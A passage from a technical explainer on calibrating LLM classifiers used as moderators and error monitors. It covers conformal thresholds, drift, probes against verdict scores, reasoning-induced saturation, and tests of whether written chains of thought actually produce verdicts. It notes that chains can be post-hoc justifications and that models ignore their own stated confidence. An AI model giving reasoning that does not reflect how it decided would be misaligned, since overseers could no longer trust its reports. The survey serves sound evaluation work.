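4. Calculate *k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *a*)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up, and take the *k*-th smallest score as the threshold.
5. Flag a new input only if its score is strictly above the threshold.

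With *n* = 1,000 negatives and a target rate *a* of 1%, (*n* + 1)(1 − *a*) is 990.99, which rounds up to 991. The threshold is therefore the 991st smallest score, and nine negatives score above it. If a new negative comes from the same source as these, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the combined order. The classifier flags it only if it takes one of the top ten places, which has a probability of 10/1,001, or just under 1%.

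The correction is tiny here, since the ordinary method would use the 990th score and give a rate of 11/1,001. It matters with small samples. With 100 negatives, a cutoff that leaves one of them above it has an expected FPR of 2/101, about twice the target, so the conformal rule picks the largest score instead. With fewer than 99 negatives, *k* is greater than *n* and no finite threshold qualifies, because a new negative would score higher than all the others more than 1% of the time.

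Finding clean negatives can be harder than calculating the threshold. Comments that moderators have cleared are often difficult cases that somebody reported, while unreported comments may include attacks that nobody noticed. If the thousand "negatives" include ten real attacks, and these have the ten highest scores, a threshold set at the 991st-lowest score will equal the score of one of those attacks. The FPR will stay low, but the classifier will miss every attack that scores no higher than the threshold.

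### What the guarantee covers

The 1% false positive rate is an average over all the calibration sets an operator might have drawn. The operator has only one, and if it happens to give a poor threshold, that threshold applies to every later message. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) warns that such a guarantee can be formally correct and still offer the operator limited reassurance.

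If the scores have no ties and the inputs are independent, the true FPR follows a Beta(ℓ, *n* + 1 − ℓ) distribution across calibration sets, where *n* is the number of negatives, *a* is the target FPR, and ℓ is (*n* + 1)*a* rounded down. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) builds on this earlier result. For 1,000 negatives and a 1% target, ℓ is 10 and the standard deviation is 0.3 percentage points. About 46% of calibration sets then give an FPR above 1%, and about 7% give one above 1.5%. With 100 negatives and the same target, about 13% of sets give an FPR above 2%.

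An operator can get a stronger guarantee by accepting lower recall. For at least 90% confidence that this particular threshold keeps the FPR below 1%, the same distribution puts the cutoff for 1,000 negatives at the 995th score instead of the 991st. Bates and colleagues developed an even stricter version that holds for all thresholds at once, so an operator can choose the target after seeing the data. With 1,000 negatives and 90% confidence, a nominal rate of 2.5% becomes an upper bound of 3.8% on the FPR.

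The guarantee also applies only to the negatives as a whole, and doesn't hold within a sub-population, as *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) notes in applying the rule to particle physics. A forum's classifier could have an FPR of 5.5% on the tenth of comments written in a particular dialect and 0.5% on the rest, for an overall FPR of exactly 1%. Separate thresholds for each group solve this, but each group then needs its own negatives, at least 99 of them for a 1% target.

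The rule does not flag inputs that tie with the threshold, so if many negatives share that score, the FPR can fall far below its target. Recall is then lower than it needs to be to meet the target. Rounding saturated scores to two decimals can create such ties, with hundreds of inputs at 1.00.

Drift is more serious because it can break the guarantee. The bound rises from *a* to *a* + ε if the new negatives differ from the old ones by a total variation distance of ε, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of inputs. A distance of 0.05 raises a 1% limit to 6%. New slang or a new topic among harmless comments can cause this drift. An attacker who disguises an insult lowers recall without changing the FPR.

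Both kinds of change can occur together. In *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026), a small classifier trained on ordinary prompts sorted them into 14 safety categories with 78.5% accuracy, which fell to 59.1% on adversarially rewritten prompts. Accuracy doesn't separate false alarms from misses, so an operator can't use these figures to determine how the FPR changed.

Conformal p-values can be used to check the threshold while the classifier is in use. An input's p-value is (1 + *k*)/(*n* + 1), where *k* is the number of calibration negatives that score at least as high. Flagging inputs with a p-value of at most *a* is the same rule as above. Among fresh negatives, about 1% should have p-values below 0.01 and about 10% below 0.1. Clearly larger shares indicate that the negatives have changed and the threshold needs recalibrating. The threshold also needs recalibrating after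 any change to the model or the prompt, and when the model is allowed to reason first, which can lower recall at a low FPR.

### ConformalGuard

*ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) tested the rule on email. It used a public corpus of 39,935 messages, reserving 2,000 legitimate messages for calibration and 7,991 messages for testing. About 71% of the positives were ordinary spam and the rest phishing, so the task was to detect unwanted mail in general, not just phishing. At a target FPR of 1%, the paper compared conformal calibration with a raw threshold, temperature scaling and isotonic regression, all three fitted on a separate validation set.

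They fine-tuned BERT, an older and much smaller language model, and used its class probability as the score. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, they prompted the model to state a probability of phishing as a number in its reply. These stated numbers are not verdict scores in the sense used here, and they were very coarse. Claude used only 11 values in the whole corpus, with none between 0.3 and 0.7.

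| Model | Distinct scores | Raw threshold: FPR / recall | Conformal threshold: FPR / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1,176 | 0.008 / 0.996 | 0.006 / 0.995 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 0.040 / 0.938 | 0.008 / 0.875 |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 0.015 / 0.887 | 0.001 / 0.564 |

For Claude, conformal calibration cut the FPR from four times the target to just below it and lowered recall by about six points. In a set of 10,000 messages of which 2% are positive, false alarms would fall from about 392 to 78, and correctly flagged positives would fall from about 188 to 175. Precision would rise from 32% to 69%. The operator would avoid roughly 25 false alarms for each additional miss, so the change is worthwhile unless a miss does more harm than 25 false alarms. This calculation assumes that the rates carry over from a test set in which half of the messages were positive.

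Temperature scaling and isotonic regression gave exactly the same results as the raw threshold for both Claude and GPT-4o. With 11 possible scores, there are only about a dozen places to put a cutoff, and rescaling the scores moves no emails across it. Conformal calibration can't separate emails that have the same score either, so it only selects a different cutoff from those available.

The improvement for Claude probably comes more from the treatment of ties than from the conformal correction. With 2,000 calibration emails, the correction moves the threshold by only one place in the ranked scores. The validation set contained 1,705 legitimate emails, so a cutoff with a true FPR of 4% should have flagged about 68 of them, while a 1% limit allows 17. Chance can't plausibly explain that gap. More likely, the 99th percentile fell on a score shared by many emails, and the raw rule flagged everything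 at or above it. A raw threshold that flagged only scores above that value might have done about as well as the conformal one. Bista and colleagues point out that a raw threshold chosen using the test labels would reproduce the conformal boundary, and they don't claim that the model gets better at telling the two classes apart.

GPT-4o gave such coarse scores that only one boundary met the target, with an FPR of 0.1%, and it missed 44% of the positives. Bista and colleagues say they would reject GPT-4o for this purpose. They got finer scores by running it at a nonzero temperature and averaging three answers per email. This produced 105 distinct scores and raised recall to 0.732 at an FPR of 0.5%, compared with 0.285 for a single run at that temperature. Breaking ties at random raised recall to 0.800, but then 17% of the decisions depended on the random draw, which would be hard to explain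 to someone whose email was blocked.

GPT-4o's token probabilities would have been an obvious alternative to stated scores. Hu also asked each model to state its confidence on a scale from 1 to 10, and these scores were better calibrated than the token probabilities for every model tested both ways. But a 1% limit on the false positive rate depends on distinctions among the few highest-scoring negatives, and a ten-point scale provides hardly any.

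Drift between the calibration and test emails affected the models differently. When the calibration emails came from the Enron company's archive and the test emails from the SpamAssassin collection, BERT's FPR rose to 2.1%. GPT-4o's FPR reached 1.7% when the two sources were swapped, while Claude's stayed below 1% both ways. Bista and colleagues recommend calibrating on at least 1,000 legitimate examples. With sets of 100, BERT's FPR averaged 0.6%, with an equally large standard deviation.

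### Choosing by review budget

Many operators can't act on an FPR limit because they only have enough staff to review perhaps 5% of the outputs. They want that 5% to include as many errors as possible. Gulati and Wunder study this case with models that judge their own mathematical solutions. They send the solutions with the lowest verdict scores to review and measure success by error recall, the share of all wrong answers that the reviewers receive.

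AUROC has an exact relation to this measure. If *e* is the share of answers that are wrong, then

average error recall over all budgets from 0% to 100% = *e*/2 + (1 − *e*) × AUROC

The formula comes from averaging error recall as the budget grows from zero to cover every answer. A share *e* of the answers added are wrong, and the rest are correct. Error recall rises evenly from 0 to 1 as wrong answers are added, so its average over them is ½. When a correct answer is added, error recall is the share of wrong answers that scored lower than it, so the average over correct answers is the AUROC. The overall average weights these two averages by *e* and 1 − *e*.

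AUROC gives a review budget of 80% as much weight as one of 5%, although hardly anyone reviews 80% of a model's answers. One classifier can therefore have a higher AUROC than another but perform worse at the budget that matters. Gulati and Wunder found such a case when they compared the verdict score with a probe.

Their probe uses the same judging prompt. They recorded the outputs of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another, at the last position before the verdict. They kept the 32 heads that best separated correct from wrong solutions in the training data and trained small neural networks on those heads' outputs to predict correctness. For Qwen2.5 7B on GSM8K, the verdict score had an AUROC of 0.873 and the probe 0.858, a difference that could be due to chance. But when 5% of the answers were reviewed, the probe caught 40% of the errors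 and the verdict score caught 31%.

The probe found more errors than the verdict score at that budget in all six combinations of model and benchmark. The gains ranged from 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points, with a median of 7.4. The largest gain was for Gemma 3 on GSM8K, where the model made 80 errors in 1,319 answers. With 66 answers sent for review, the probe found 39 of the errors and the verdict score found 21. The error rate among the unreviewed answers was 3.3% with the probe and 4.7% with the verdict score.

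A strong probe can still show only a small gain in recall. Llama 3.1 8B got 49% of its MATH answers wrong, so reviewing 5% of the answers could catch at most about a tenth of the errors. The probe reached that ceiling, so nearly every answer it selected was wrong, but its advantage was only two points. The advantage became less consistent with larger review budgets, and at 20% it had vanished for Gemma and Qwen on GSM8K.

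The probe also did worse when it was trained on one benchmark and tested on the other. Its AUROC fell by between 0.040 and 0.270, and the verdict score, which needs no training, beat it in five of the six comparisons. The benchmarks also differed in numerical precision and permitted solution length, so the difference in mathematics may not be the only cause. Even so, an operator without labelled examples from the task is better off using the verdict score.

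### What the score leaves out

The probe and the verdict score come from the same pass through the same model. Since the probe ranks errors better within a benchmark, the activations must contain information about errors that doesn't reach the probabilities of "YES" and "NO".

Part of that information is superficial. Gulati and Wunder trained another detector without activations, using only seven surface features of the solution, such as its length and the number of digits. For Llama on MATH, this detector had an AUROC of 0.780, compared with 0.696 for the verdict score. Long, messy solutions are more often wrong, and the verdict score evidently reflected this poorly. However, the probe's AUROC here was 0.865, and it was still 0.853 after the researchers removed whatever a linear model could predict from the seven features. Most of the probe's advantage therefore came from something other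 than these features.

The comparison also favours the probe because the probe learned from thousands of labelled solutions, while the verdict score used none. Using labels to rescale the verdict score wouldn't have improved its ranking, but a classifier trained on the score together with other visible evidence might have narrowed the gap. Gulati and Wunder say that comparing the probe with such a classifier would have been fairer.

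It is also unclear whether the probe detects the solution's correctness or the model's belief that it is correct, which the probe might capture more precisely than the verdict score does. A model's belief usually agrees with the facts, so a probe trained on correctness labels can score well either way.

Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, separates correctness from the model's belief by looking only at cases where they conflict. For example, a model might answer 197 to 14 × 14 and say that this is right, but reject a correct answer it gives to another question. A probe for correctness should rank the rejected correct answer higher, while a probe for belief should rank the 197 higher. Lu built a probe from the average difference in activations between correct and wrong answers in one domain, either mathematics or questions about film actors, and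 applied it to conflict cases in the other. In all eight tests, on four models with up to 14 billion parameters, the probe ranked wrong answers the model endorsed above correct ones it rejected with a probability between 0.57 and 0.87.

This makes it a serious possibility that Gulati and Wunder's probe tracks what the model believes, but doesn't establish it. Lu used a simple average difference, read the activations before asking the model for its judgement, and kept only confident judgements. Gulati and Wunder trained a more flexible classifier on activations from the judging prompt, and they did not test conflict cases. A helpful experiment would check whether their probe ranks the wrong solutions the model marked YES above or below the correct ones it marked NO.

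## How reasoning before the verdict changes the score

Many newer classifiers write a chain of thought before they give a verdict. For the parking comment, such a model might first work out whether "only an idiot would" insults anyone in particular. The verdict score then depends on the chain of thought as well as the comment, which changes what the score means and how well a threshold works on it.

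### One chain out of many

A model samples its chain token by token, so it can write many different chains for the same comment. If *x* is the input and *r* a chain, the probability that the model ends with a yes is

P(yes | *x*) = Σ P(*r* | *x*) × P(yes | *x*, *r*), summed over all chains *r*

Each chain is weighted by its probability. A score read at the end of one chain is P(yes | *x*, *r*) for that chain alone.

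Suppose 70% of the chains for a comment end at a score of 0.99 and the other 30% at 0.02. The full probability is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.02, or about 0.70. A single reading gives either 0.99 or 0.02, both of which look nearly certain, and never 0.70. A forum with a threshold of 0.9 would remove the comment in 70% of runs and leave it up in the rest. Greedy decoding makes the result more repeatable, but only because it keeps producing the same chain.

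The score without any reasoning isn't the full probability either. When the prompt makes the model answer at once, the score is the probability given an empty chain of reasoning, which the model would hardly ever write if it were free to reason. For this comment, that score could be 0.4 or 0.9, and we can't tell which from the formula.

### What several chains recover and cost

Averaging the scores from several sampled chains gives an estimate of the full probability. In the example, the standard error of this estimate is 0.14 with ten chains and 0.04 with a hundred. The fraction of chains that end in a yes is almost as precise, because nearly all the uncertainty is about which chain the model writes. An operator who can't see the token probabilities therefore loses little precision by counting verdicts.

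Averaging over several chains requires a full run of the model for each one. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) timed a 3-billion-parameter safety classifier that reasons about text and images. The classifier wrote about 238 tokens per verdict and took 10.1 seconds, while a 2-billion-parameter classifier that outputs only a label took 68 milliseconds. Ten chains from the reasoning classifier would require about 2,400 tokens per message, although a server can generate them in parallel. If the chains are saturated, with each probability near 0 or 1, ten of them also produce only about eleven distinct averages. Working within a 1% FPR limit would then be difficult for the same reason as with the coarse stated scores in the email test.

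Some evidence suggests that averaging over several reasoned answers is useful. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, sampled ten reasoned answers per prompt from open models on science and mathematics questions. For multiple-choice questions, the model judged each option separately as correct or incorrect, which is close to yes/no classification. The share of samples that agreed was well calibrated, unlike the other three methods, which included P(True) and stated confidence. This result doesn't show whether averaging improves recall at a strict limit.

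Averaging the score over several chains matters mainly for inputs on which the chains disagree. When Na drew repeated chains for the same input, the verdict rarely changed, so for most inputs a single chain probably puts the score on the same side of 0.5 as the average would.

### Recall at a 1% false positive rate

Chegini and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of scores with and without reasoning. They used nine test sets for safety classification, where the model decides whether a user's prompt or a chatbot's response is unsafe. They used six datasets for hallucination detection, where the model decides whether a document supports an answer.

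They tested five general models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, three reasoning models (QwQ-32B, K2-Think and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1), and three fine-tuned classifiers. They trained one of the classifiers, a Llama 3 8B model, on safety labels with written reasoning. The other two, Lynx-8B and Lynx-70B, specialise in detecting hallucinations.

In the direct mode, the researchers appended the opening of an answer field to the prompt and read the probabilities of "Safe" and "Unsafe", or "PASS" and "FAIL", as the next token. In the reasoning mode, they did the same after the finished reasoning chain. They turned off the reasoning models' chains by inserting an empty pair of thinking tags. This method of reading the probabilities looks sound. In a check on Qwen2.5 32B, the two labels together averaged at least 95% of the probability in every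 test set, and writing them in capitals or lower case didn't change the pattern.

The table gives averages in percent, weighted by the size of the test sets.

| Model and task | Accuracy: direct / reasoning | Recall at 1% FPR: direct / reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, safety | 76.9 / 80.6 | 40.0 / 13.8 |
| QwQ-32B, safety | 80.4 / 80.6 | 31.7 / 8.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled), safety | 81.9 / 80.2 | 39.9 / 22.3 |
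| Lynx-8B, hallucinations | 71.9 / 83.0 | 46.5 / 35.4 |
| QwQ-32B, hallucinations | 81.4 / 85.8 | 51.8 / 39.2 |
| K2-Think, hallucinations | 83.1 / 85.7 | 54.4 / 53.3 |

Reasoning raised accuracy in 16 of the 19 combinations of model and task, but it lowered average recall at 1% FPR in all 19, by 1 to 26 points. For the fine-tuned safety model, the gap was smaller at higher FPR limits but still large. At 5% FPR, its recall was 62.6% in the direct mode and 46.0% with reasoning. On hallucinations, QwQ-32B's recall was the same in both modes at 3% FPR and higher with reasoning at 5%.

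Reasoning improves accuracy partly because accuracy is measured at a cutoff of 0.5, and the fine-tuned model's direct scores often fell on the wrong side of it. On OpenAI's moderation benchmark, Chegini and colleagues report that reasoning raised this model's accuracy from 66.6% to 81.4% but lowered its AUROC from 0.950 to 0.921. The direct scores therefore ranked the inputs better and only needed a different threshold. An operator who already sets the threshold on labelled data gains nothing from this kind of improvement.

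On hallucination detection, by contrast, QwQ-32B's overall ranking improved with reasoning (AUROC rose from 0.889 to 0.921), but the very top of the ranking, where a 1% limit applies, got worse.

### How errors become confident

In the direct mode, the fine-tuned safety model gave many inputs scores between 0.3 and 0.7, and its mistakes tended to fall in that range too. After reasoning, most scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9, including those for its mistakes. Na found even stronger saturation in the 3-billion-parameter classifier, with 99.8% of its scores at 0 or 1. At a 1% false positive rate, that classifier kept only about a tenth of its recall.

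Recall falls when reasoning raises the scores of harmless inputs above those of harmful ones, or when it produces ties. Saturation doesn't lower recall by itself, because pushing scores towards 0 and 1 preserves their order. Suppose a forum has 1,000 harmless comments and allows ten false alarms. If reasoning pushes 30 of them above 0.99, the threshold must also be above 0.99, and the forum misses every attack that scores below it. In the direct mode, the same 30 comments might score 0.7, below most of the clear attacks.

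Some of the ties may come from rounding. Na ran the models in bfloat16, a low-precision number format in which the largest value below 1 is about 0.996, so a probability of 0.999 rounds to exactly 1. Computing the log-odds from the logits at higher precision would restore part of the order, but it wouldn't lower a harmless comment that the reasoning chain has moved to the top of the ranking.

Chegini and colleagues observed this within individual chains by cutting the reasoning off after each token, appending the answer field and reading the score. In one example, a user asked for a script for a one-minute video about making money with AI tools, a request the dataset labels as safe. Llama 3 8B's probability of "Unsafe" started at 9%. It fell to 0% as the model wrote that the request was creative and possibly educational, then rose to 37% and 65% around the word "However". The model then wrote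 that people who want to make money may be vulnerable to scams, and the probability reached 99% by the end of the chain.

They then averaged such curves over all the false positives, and the average rose towards 1 for every model and task they plotted. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a false positive is by definition an input that ended above 0.5, so any that started lower must have risen. The same curves for correctly cleared inputs would presumably fall. But this selection doesn't explain why the wrong scores end so close to 1, and it is those very high scores that hurt performance at a strict limit.

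Reasoning also removes false alarms. On safety, Llama 3 8B in direct mode flagged 1,095 safe inputs at a cutoff of 0.5. With reasoning, it cleared 705 of them and flagged 63 new ones, which left 453, fewer than half as many. How well the model performs under a 1% limit on false alarms, however, depends on how high the remaining ones score.

Telling the model to argue both sides helped little. On one safety test set, Llama 3 8B had a recall of 44.0% at a 1% false positive rate when it answered directly and 15.9% with ordinary reasoning. When it had to list reasons for "Safe" and reasons for "Unsafe" before deciding, recall was about 21%, whichever list came first.

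### Where reasoning raises recall

CovidQA, a set of questions about medical articles on COVID-19, is the clearest exception. QwQ-32B detected 70.6% of the hallucinated answers at 1% FPR with reasoning and 26.6% without it. Chegini and colleagues attribute this to the model's low FPR on the dataset, which was only 2.4% at the ordinary cutoff of 0.5. Lowering the FPR to 1% by changing the threshold means eliminating a little over half of the false alarms. On all the safety test sets together, QwQ-32B's FPR with reasoning was 17.3%, so reaching 1% means eliminating about 94% of the false alarms.

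The explanation is reasonable but incomplete. In Chegini and colleagues' per-dataset results, K2-Think, DeepSeek-R1 and the two larger Qwen2.5 models also did better on CovidQA with reasoning. Lynx-8B did not, although its FPR with reasoning was also low, at 4.2%. Its recall fell from 68.8% without reasoning to 57.4% with it.

On FinanceBench, where the answers concern company filings, the benefit of reasoning depends heavily on the FPR limit. Reasoning raised QwQ-32B's accuracy from 60.2% to 89.5%. Recall rose only from 10.2% to 15.8% at an FPR of 1%, but from 29.6% to 92.0% at an FPR of 15%. An operator who sends flagged answers to a second check, and can accept checking 15% of the correct ones, should clearly let this model reason, but one who blocks flagged answers outright gains much less from it.

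### Confidence stated in words

A reasoning model could also output its confidence as a number, which would avoid relying on the saturated token. Chegini and colleagues tried this on the safety task by prompting QwQ-32B for a label and a confidence from 0 to 100. They used the same prompt to get both the label's token probability and the confidence number.

| Score | Recall at 1% FPR, direct | Recall at 1% FPR, reasoning |
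|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| Stated confidence | 10.0% | 15.5% |

In the direct mode, the token score was three times as good as stated confidence. With reasoning, their averages were nearly equal. Stated confidence did better on three of the nine test sets, but on four others its recall was zero because too many harmless inputs shared the highest values. The two scores ranked the inputs similarly overall, with a rank correlation above 0.8 in both modes, so stated confidence is weak mostly because it is too coarse.

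With reasoning, the token score's recall at 1% FPR was 8.1% in the main experiment and 16.8% here, for the same model and test sets. The obvious difference is the prompt, so a change of wording can double recall at this limit, and small gaps between methods deserve some suspicion.

A model may also fail to act on the confidence it states. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told ten models that they would get one point for a correct answer, nothing for abstaining and a penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 10, a model should answer only if it is at least 10/11, or about 91%, confident. The models almost never abstained, even when the penalty reached 100. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of questions, GPT-5-mini stated an average confidence of 67% under penalties of 10 or more, and its choice to answer or abstain matched the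 optimal rule in only 26% of cases.

When Wang and colleagues applied the rule to the stated numbers themselves, GPT-5-mini's normalised score rose from −0.54 to −0.09, still below the 0 it would earn by always abstaining. The numbers therefore contained useful information that the model didn't use in its own decisions. Wang and colleagues didn't test token probabilities or moderation, but there too the software should apply the threshold, because the model can't be relied on to do so.

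### Asking for certainty

Chegini and colleagues nevertheless got better scores by telling the model to answer "Unsafe" only if it was at least a given percentage certain, which they varied from 60% to 99%. At 90%, recall in the reasoning mode on ToxicChat, a set of real conversations with a chatbot, rose from 21.5% to 40.1% for QwQ-32B and from 35.9% to 55.0% for K2-Think. The direct mode improved less or stayed the same, but remained better overall.

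This is consistent with the result of Wang and colleagues. Recall at 1% FPR is measured at a threshold the researchers set on the token score, so the instruction can improve the order of the scores without making the model follow a 90% rule. Perhaps the instruction reduces how much of the reasoning is about remote harms, such as the scams in the video example. An operator should treat the percentage as part of the prompt's wording and try several values.

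### Averaging the two modes

The more effective remedy is to average the score read directly with the score read after the model reasons. On hallucination detection, Chegini and colleagues found that averaging gave QwQ-32B a recall of 58.0% at 1% FPR, compared with 51.8% for the direct mode and 39.2% for reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 55.9%, 51.3% and 35.0%. On CovidQA, averaging QwQ-32B's scores gave 79.2%, better than either mode alone.

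This works because the reasoned score saturates near 0 or 1. Suppose the chain flags two comments at 0.99, and their direct scores are 0.8 and 0.3. Their averages are 0.90 and 0.65. A third comment has a direct score of 0.9, but the chain clears it at 0.02, so its average is 0.46. The reasoned verdict places each comment in the upper or lower half of the score range, and the direct score ranks the comments within each half. A strict threshold then flags only comments that the chain also flags, starting with those that have the highest direct scores.

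The average's accuracy at a cutoff of 0.5 should therefore stay close to the reasoning mode's, and it does, even where reasoning is the less accurate mode. On PubMedQA, another medical dataset, QwQ-32B's accuracy was 89.6% when answering directly, 83.7% with reasoning and 84.1% with the average. So Chegini and colleagues overstate slightly when they say the average matches the better mode on each dataset.

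The benefit was also smaller for safety. Compared with the direct mode, averaging raised Qwen2.5 7B's recall from 33.5% to 34.3% but lowered Qwen2.5 32B's from 36.1% to 33.0%.

Averaging the direct and reasoned scores takes little extra computation if the model is already generating a reasoning chain, since the direct score needs only one more short call. Anyone who stores scores as log-odds should convert them back to probabilities before averaging. Otherwise, log-odds of 12 from a chain would far outweigh log-odds of 1 from the direct reading, and the average would be hardly different from the reasoned score.

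### Training with and without reasoning

Chegini and colleagues tested the same model with and without reasoning. Their fine-tuned safety classifier had learned to reason before answering, so switching its reasoning off may have lowered its accuracy. To avoid this problem, Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, trained two copies of Llama 3.2 1B on the same 127,465 conversations with the same settings. One learned to write a chain of reasoning and then the verdict, the other only the verdict. Over three training runs each, the average F1 was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without, a difference well within the variation between runs of up to 0.4.

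In a second pair, based on the older T5 model, the version without reasoning scored higher, 80.02 to 72.97. Na attributes the gap to a peculiarity of that architecture and doesn't base the argument on this result.

The same paper introduces LeanGuard, a classifier with 395 million parameters that reads the whole input at once and outputs class probabilities without generating text. Its F1 was 82.90, while GuardReasoner, a published reasoning classifier trained on the same data, reached 82.05 with one billion parameters and 82.50 with three billion. At a 1% FPR, LeanGuard's recall was 44.8% and the reasoning classifier's 10.1%. That gap resembles the one Chegini and colleagues found, but it can't be attributed to reasoning alone, because the two models differ in architecture, size and pretraining. Na acknowledges this for the F1 scores and bases the claim about reasoning on the Llama pair.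 The paper's conclusion extends that claim to models with three billion parameters, but the paper reports no matched pair at that size.

ResponseGuard, the classifier for text and images, has the same limitation, because its base model differs from that of the reasoning classifier Na compared it with. ResponseGuard was slightly better at judging chatbots' responses (an F1 of 77.3 against 76.6) but worse at judging users' prompts (75.9 against 78.7). Most of the deficit came from prompts that consist of images. Na suspects that the cause is the image-processing component, which both designs leave untrained, but didn't test this.

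### How far these results reach

Reasoning saturates the score in some models but not in others. Müller and colleagues read the probabilities of the answer letters after models reasoned about multiple-choice questions. In OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral, nearly all the probability went to one letter. In DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 it stayed spread out, and these models were calibrated at least as well as the base models. gpt-oss and Magistral committed to an answer early in their reasoning, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 kept weighing alternatives and produced much longer text. Müller and colleagues suspect that differences in training explain this, but they don't have access to the details.

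They also found that ordinary instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, saturates many models' scores even without reasoning. The scores that Gulati and Wunder audited were saturated in the same way, although their models answered only YES or NO.

The result for DeepSeek-R1 seems to conflict with that of Chegini and colleagues, whose distilled version lost almost half its recall on safety. Both results can be right, since one concerns calibration and the other recall at a strict limit, and the tasks also differed.

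Task difficulty is probably the most important limit on how much reasoning helps. Na notes that the usual safety benchmarks may be too easy for reasoning to make a difference. Projecting LeanGuard's internal representation onto a single line separated harmful from harmless inputs with an AUROC of 0.926, which leaves little for a reasoning chain to work out. Na expects chains to help with policies that take several steps to apply, rules that combine conditions, and decisions that require looking something up. The large gains on FinanceBench fit that expectation. By this standard, a forum rule that bans medical claims unless a linked source supports them is harder to apply than one that bans personal attacks.

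All the token scores in these comparisons come from open models, and the models used by Chegini and colleagues and by Na have 1 to 70 billion parameters. A larger model might make fewer confident mistakes and lose less recall, as K2-Think did on hallucinations, or its scores might saturate further. Anyone choosing between the modes can test their own classifier by scoring the same labelled inputs both ways and comparing recall at the FPR they intend to use.

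## Testing whether the written reasoning produced the verdict

A chain of thought comes before the verdict and so can influence it, but the order alone doesn't show that it did. For the parking comment, a model might write that "idiot" insults other drivers, conclude that the comment breaks the rule and answer "yes". But that answer might already have been certain before the model wrote anything. Telling these cases apart requires changing the chain and checking whether the verdict changes.

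*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) established this approach by cutting chains of reasoning short, inserting mistakes into them and measuring how often the final answer changed. How much the answer depended on the chain varied with the task and the model's size, and larger models' answers sometimes did not depend on the written reasoning. Researchers now also sample new chains, delete chains, and track the verdict score from step to step. These tests measure different things, so a chain can affect the verdict in one test and not in another.

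### Sampling another chain

The easiest test is to run the same input again and let the model write a new chain of reasoning. In the ResponseGuard paper, Na did this with GuardReasoner-VL-3B, the reasoning classifier that competes with ResponseGuard (ResponseGuard itself writes no chain). Na sampled five chains per input at a moderate temperature and compared their verdicts in pairs. The two verdicts differed in 2.5% of text cases and 7.8% of image cases. Chain length had almost no correlation with whether the verdict was right. In the LeanGuard paper, Na resampled the chains of a text-only reasoning classifier, and the majority verdict changed on 5.08% of inputs.

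Such averages can hide a small group of very unstable inputs. If a model answers "yes" in a share *q* of its chains, two independent chains disagree with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*), which is 0.42 when *q* is 0.7. If 6% of inputs had *q* = 0.7 and the verdict never changed on the rest, the average would be 2.5%. The 5.08% is also on a different scale. If it is the rate at which one verdict differs from the majority, two chains would disagree on roughly 5% to 10% of inputs. The two tests also count for less than two independent results, because one author ran both on closely related classifiers.

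The flip rate can't establish Na's conclusion that the classifier settles on its verdict first and then writes a justification. A low flip rate shows that it hardly matters which of its usual chains the model writes, but the model might still need to write one. For example, if a model is asked whether 17 × 24 is more than 400, it will multiply the numbers, get 408 and answer "yes" in every competent chain. The flip rate is zero, although the model may depend entirely on the multiplication.

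Na also argues from information theory that the chain can't add information about the right verdict that the input lacks, because the model generates the chain from the input. But a chain can make the verdict easier to compute, as the multiplication does, and Na concedes this.

In a second measurement from the LeanGuard paper, Na trained a probe on the classifier's hidden state at the verdict and applied it to states from earlier in the reasoning chain. The probe's confidence in "harmful" averaged about 0.67 at both an early token and the verdict. But an average can stay the same while confidence rises on some inputs and falls on others, and the early token is already part of the chain. The measurement is therefore consistent with Na's conclusion but doesn't show that the verdict was fixed before the reasoning began.

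### Removing the chain

The resampling test also requires the verdict the same model gives on the same input without a chain. If the resampled chains all lead to that direct verdict, the model didn't need a chain for that input. If they agree on a different verdict, they probably all carry out the same steps, which the model needed to reach that verdict.

Na's matched Llama models, which scored almost the same with and without reasoning, don't quite provide this comparison, because two separately trained models can reach the same F1 while disagreeing about many inputs. Chegini and colleagues' counts of false alarms come closer. In their Llama 3 8B, reasoning reversed hundreds of the direct verdicts on safe inputs, which would be unlikely if the chain only justified an answer that was already settled.

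In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) removed chains of thought more systematically. They tested five instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on four yes/no tasks. The models had to detect anachronisms (such as a soldier at Iwo Jima with an iPhone), decide whether a conclusion follows from premises about the order of objects, judge whether an action is socially acceptable, and judge whether a sentence about sport is plausible.

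For each model and task, Cox and colleagues took 50 correct answers that the model had given with reasoning. In one test, they replaced the reasoning with "..." and asked for the answer again. In another, they replaced it with a version that GPT-5 had edited to imply the opposite answer. The table gives the range across the five models and how much reasoning changed accuracy on the full test set.

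| Task | Accuracy gain from reasoning (points) | Answers changed when dots replaced the chain | Answers changed when the chain contained an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social acceptability | −1.4 to 2.6 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Anachronisms | −10.4 to 11.8 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Sports plausibility | 7.4 to 11.2 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | −0.2 to 24.2 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

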